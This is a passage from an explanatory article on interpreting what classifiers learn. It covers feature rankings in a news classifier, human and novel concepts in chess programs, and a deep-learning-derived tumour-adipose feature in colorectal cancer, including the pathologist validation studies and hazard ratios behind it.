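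Unlike expert lists and concept activation vectors, this method does not require anyone to name a concept before the search begins, so its ranking can include a shortcut that no expert would have thought of. But correlated features are still a problem. Suppose one internal feature responds to match scores and another to team names. Sports reports contain both, so both features will rank high even if the classifier uses only one of them. Kerrigan and colleagues acknowledge that their rankings are correlational and do not show whether a concept has any causal effect on the predictions.

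The names people give to internal features can also be wrong. The strongest activations of one feature all concerned nuclear weapons, but weaker ones seemed to concern international conflict in general. Another feature responded most strongly to the Space Shuttle and more weakly to the word "shuttled" in an article that was not about space. The ranking counts a weak activation as much as a strong one, so an expert who saw only the strongest examples could approve of a feature because it matched a familiar concept, even though its score came mostly from something else.

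Five doctoral students who tried the tool found the rankings useful, but some of the features had no clear meaning or did not respond as expected when the students typed in test sentences. To find out whether the classifier uses a feature, researchers would have to change the feature's activity and check whether the predicted class changes, much as others amplified the Golden Gate Bridge pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet. Matched and shuffled-label controls would be as useful here as they were for the melanoma audit.

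### Unfamiliar concepts in chess programs

A model that relies on something experts do not recognise may have found a shortcut or something new. Chess is a convenient place to study the second possibility because the best programs play better than any human, so their unfamiliar ideas deserve serious attention.

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a chess model that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, in its early layers with up to 85 per cent accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strong play, accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent. A poor match with human concepts therefore doesn't necessarily mean poor play.

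In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach such concepts to people. They searched the internal activity of AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess by playing against itself, for directions that represent concepts. They kept only the concepts that were new compared with human play and could be taught. Four grandmasters studied chess positions that illustrated these concepts, and all four improved. Four players are too few to tell how much of the improvement came from the concepts rather than practice, but the experiment tests more than whether an expert finds an explanation convincing, because the grandmasters had to use what they had learned.

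### Tumour cells next to fat

In medicine, researchers can test an unfamiliar feature on new patients without using the classifier. The best-documented case began with *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning* (Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues, 2021). Their network predicted survival from microscope images of tumours, with AUCs of 0.70 and 0.69 in two groups of patients not used in training. Facts that doctors already use, such as how far the tumour has spread, accounted for only 18 per cent of the variation in its scores, so a comparison with an expert list would have shown a mismatch.

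To find out what else was related to the scores, the researchers used another network to sort small patches of the images into 200 groups by appearance. The amount of each group in a patient's images accounted for 73 to 80 per cent of the variation in the scores. The group most strongly associated with high predicted risk showed small clusters of tumour cells next to fat, which the researchers called the tumor-adipose feature. On its own, the amount of this feature predicted survival almost as well as the first network did, with AUCs of 0.66 and 0.68. People could also learn to recognise the feature with 87 to 95.5 per cent accuracy.

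At this stage, researchers had only shown that the feature correlated with the network's scores, as with the news classifier's rankings. Nobody had added or removed fat in the images to see whether the scores changed. But researchers can test whether the feature predicts patients' survival even if they don't know whether the network relies on it.

L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues describe such a test in *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*. Two pathologists at a hospital in Monza, Italy, studied example images of the feature, then looked for it in slides from 258 patients without knowing the patients' outcomes. The table gives hazard ratios, which compare death rates. A ratio of 1.55 means that patients with the feature died at 1.55 times the rate of the comparison group, after adjusting for cancer stage.

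| Comparison | Death from any cause (95% interval) | Death from the cancer (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature in several places or widespread, compared with one place or none | 1.55 (1.07 to 2.25) | 1.86 (0.95 to 3.62) |
| Feature widespread, compared with none | 1.87 (1.23 to 2.85) | 2.29 (1.09 to 4.70) |

The planned comparison in the first row was statistically significant for death from any cause but not for death from the cancer, which only 36 patients died of. Patients whose feature appeared in several places but was not widespread had no higher risk than those without it, so the association came from the widespread cases. The pathologists agreed on whether the feature was widespread in 90 per cent of cases. The confirmation used new patients and did not require the network, but some of the researchers had also worked on the original study.

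More independent support came from pathologists in Augsburg, Germany, who had noticed a similar sign by eye. They count a tumour as positive only if its cells directly touch fat cells, with no other tissue or inflammation in between. Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024) compared this definition with the network's feature in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*. Of 175 image patches with the network's feature, 117 (67 per cent) met the pathologists' definition, while none of the 125 patches without the feature did.

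About a third of the 138 tumours without direct contact between tumour cells and fat still had the network's feature, meaning that tumour cells lay close to fat. In these patients, the feature was not significantly associated with a worse outcome. The group was small, so the analysis could have missed a modest effect, but the result suggests that direct contact is what matters and that the network's feature was a broader version of it.

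There is now much more evidence for direct contact. Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues (2026), in *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, combined results for 5,932 patients and found that those with the sign died of colorectal cancer at 1.77 times the rate of other patients (95 per cent interval 1.55 to 2.01). These results use the pathologists' definition of the sign, so they support the network's feature only as far as the two overlap. All the studies looked back at patients whose outcomes were already known, and Reitsam and colleagues call for studies that follow new patients.
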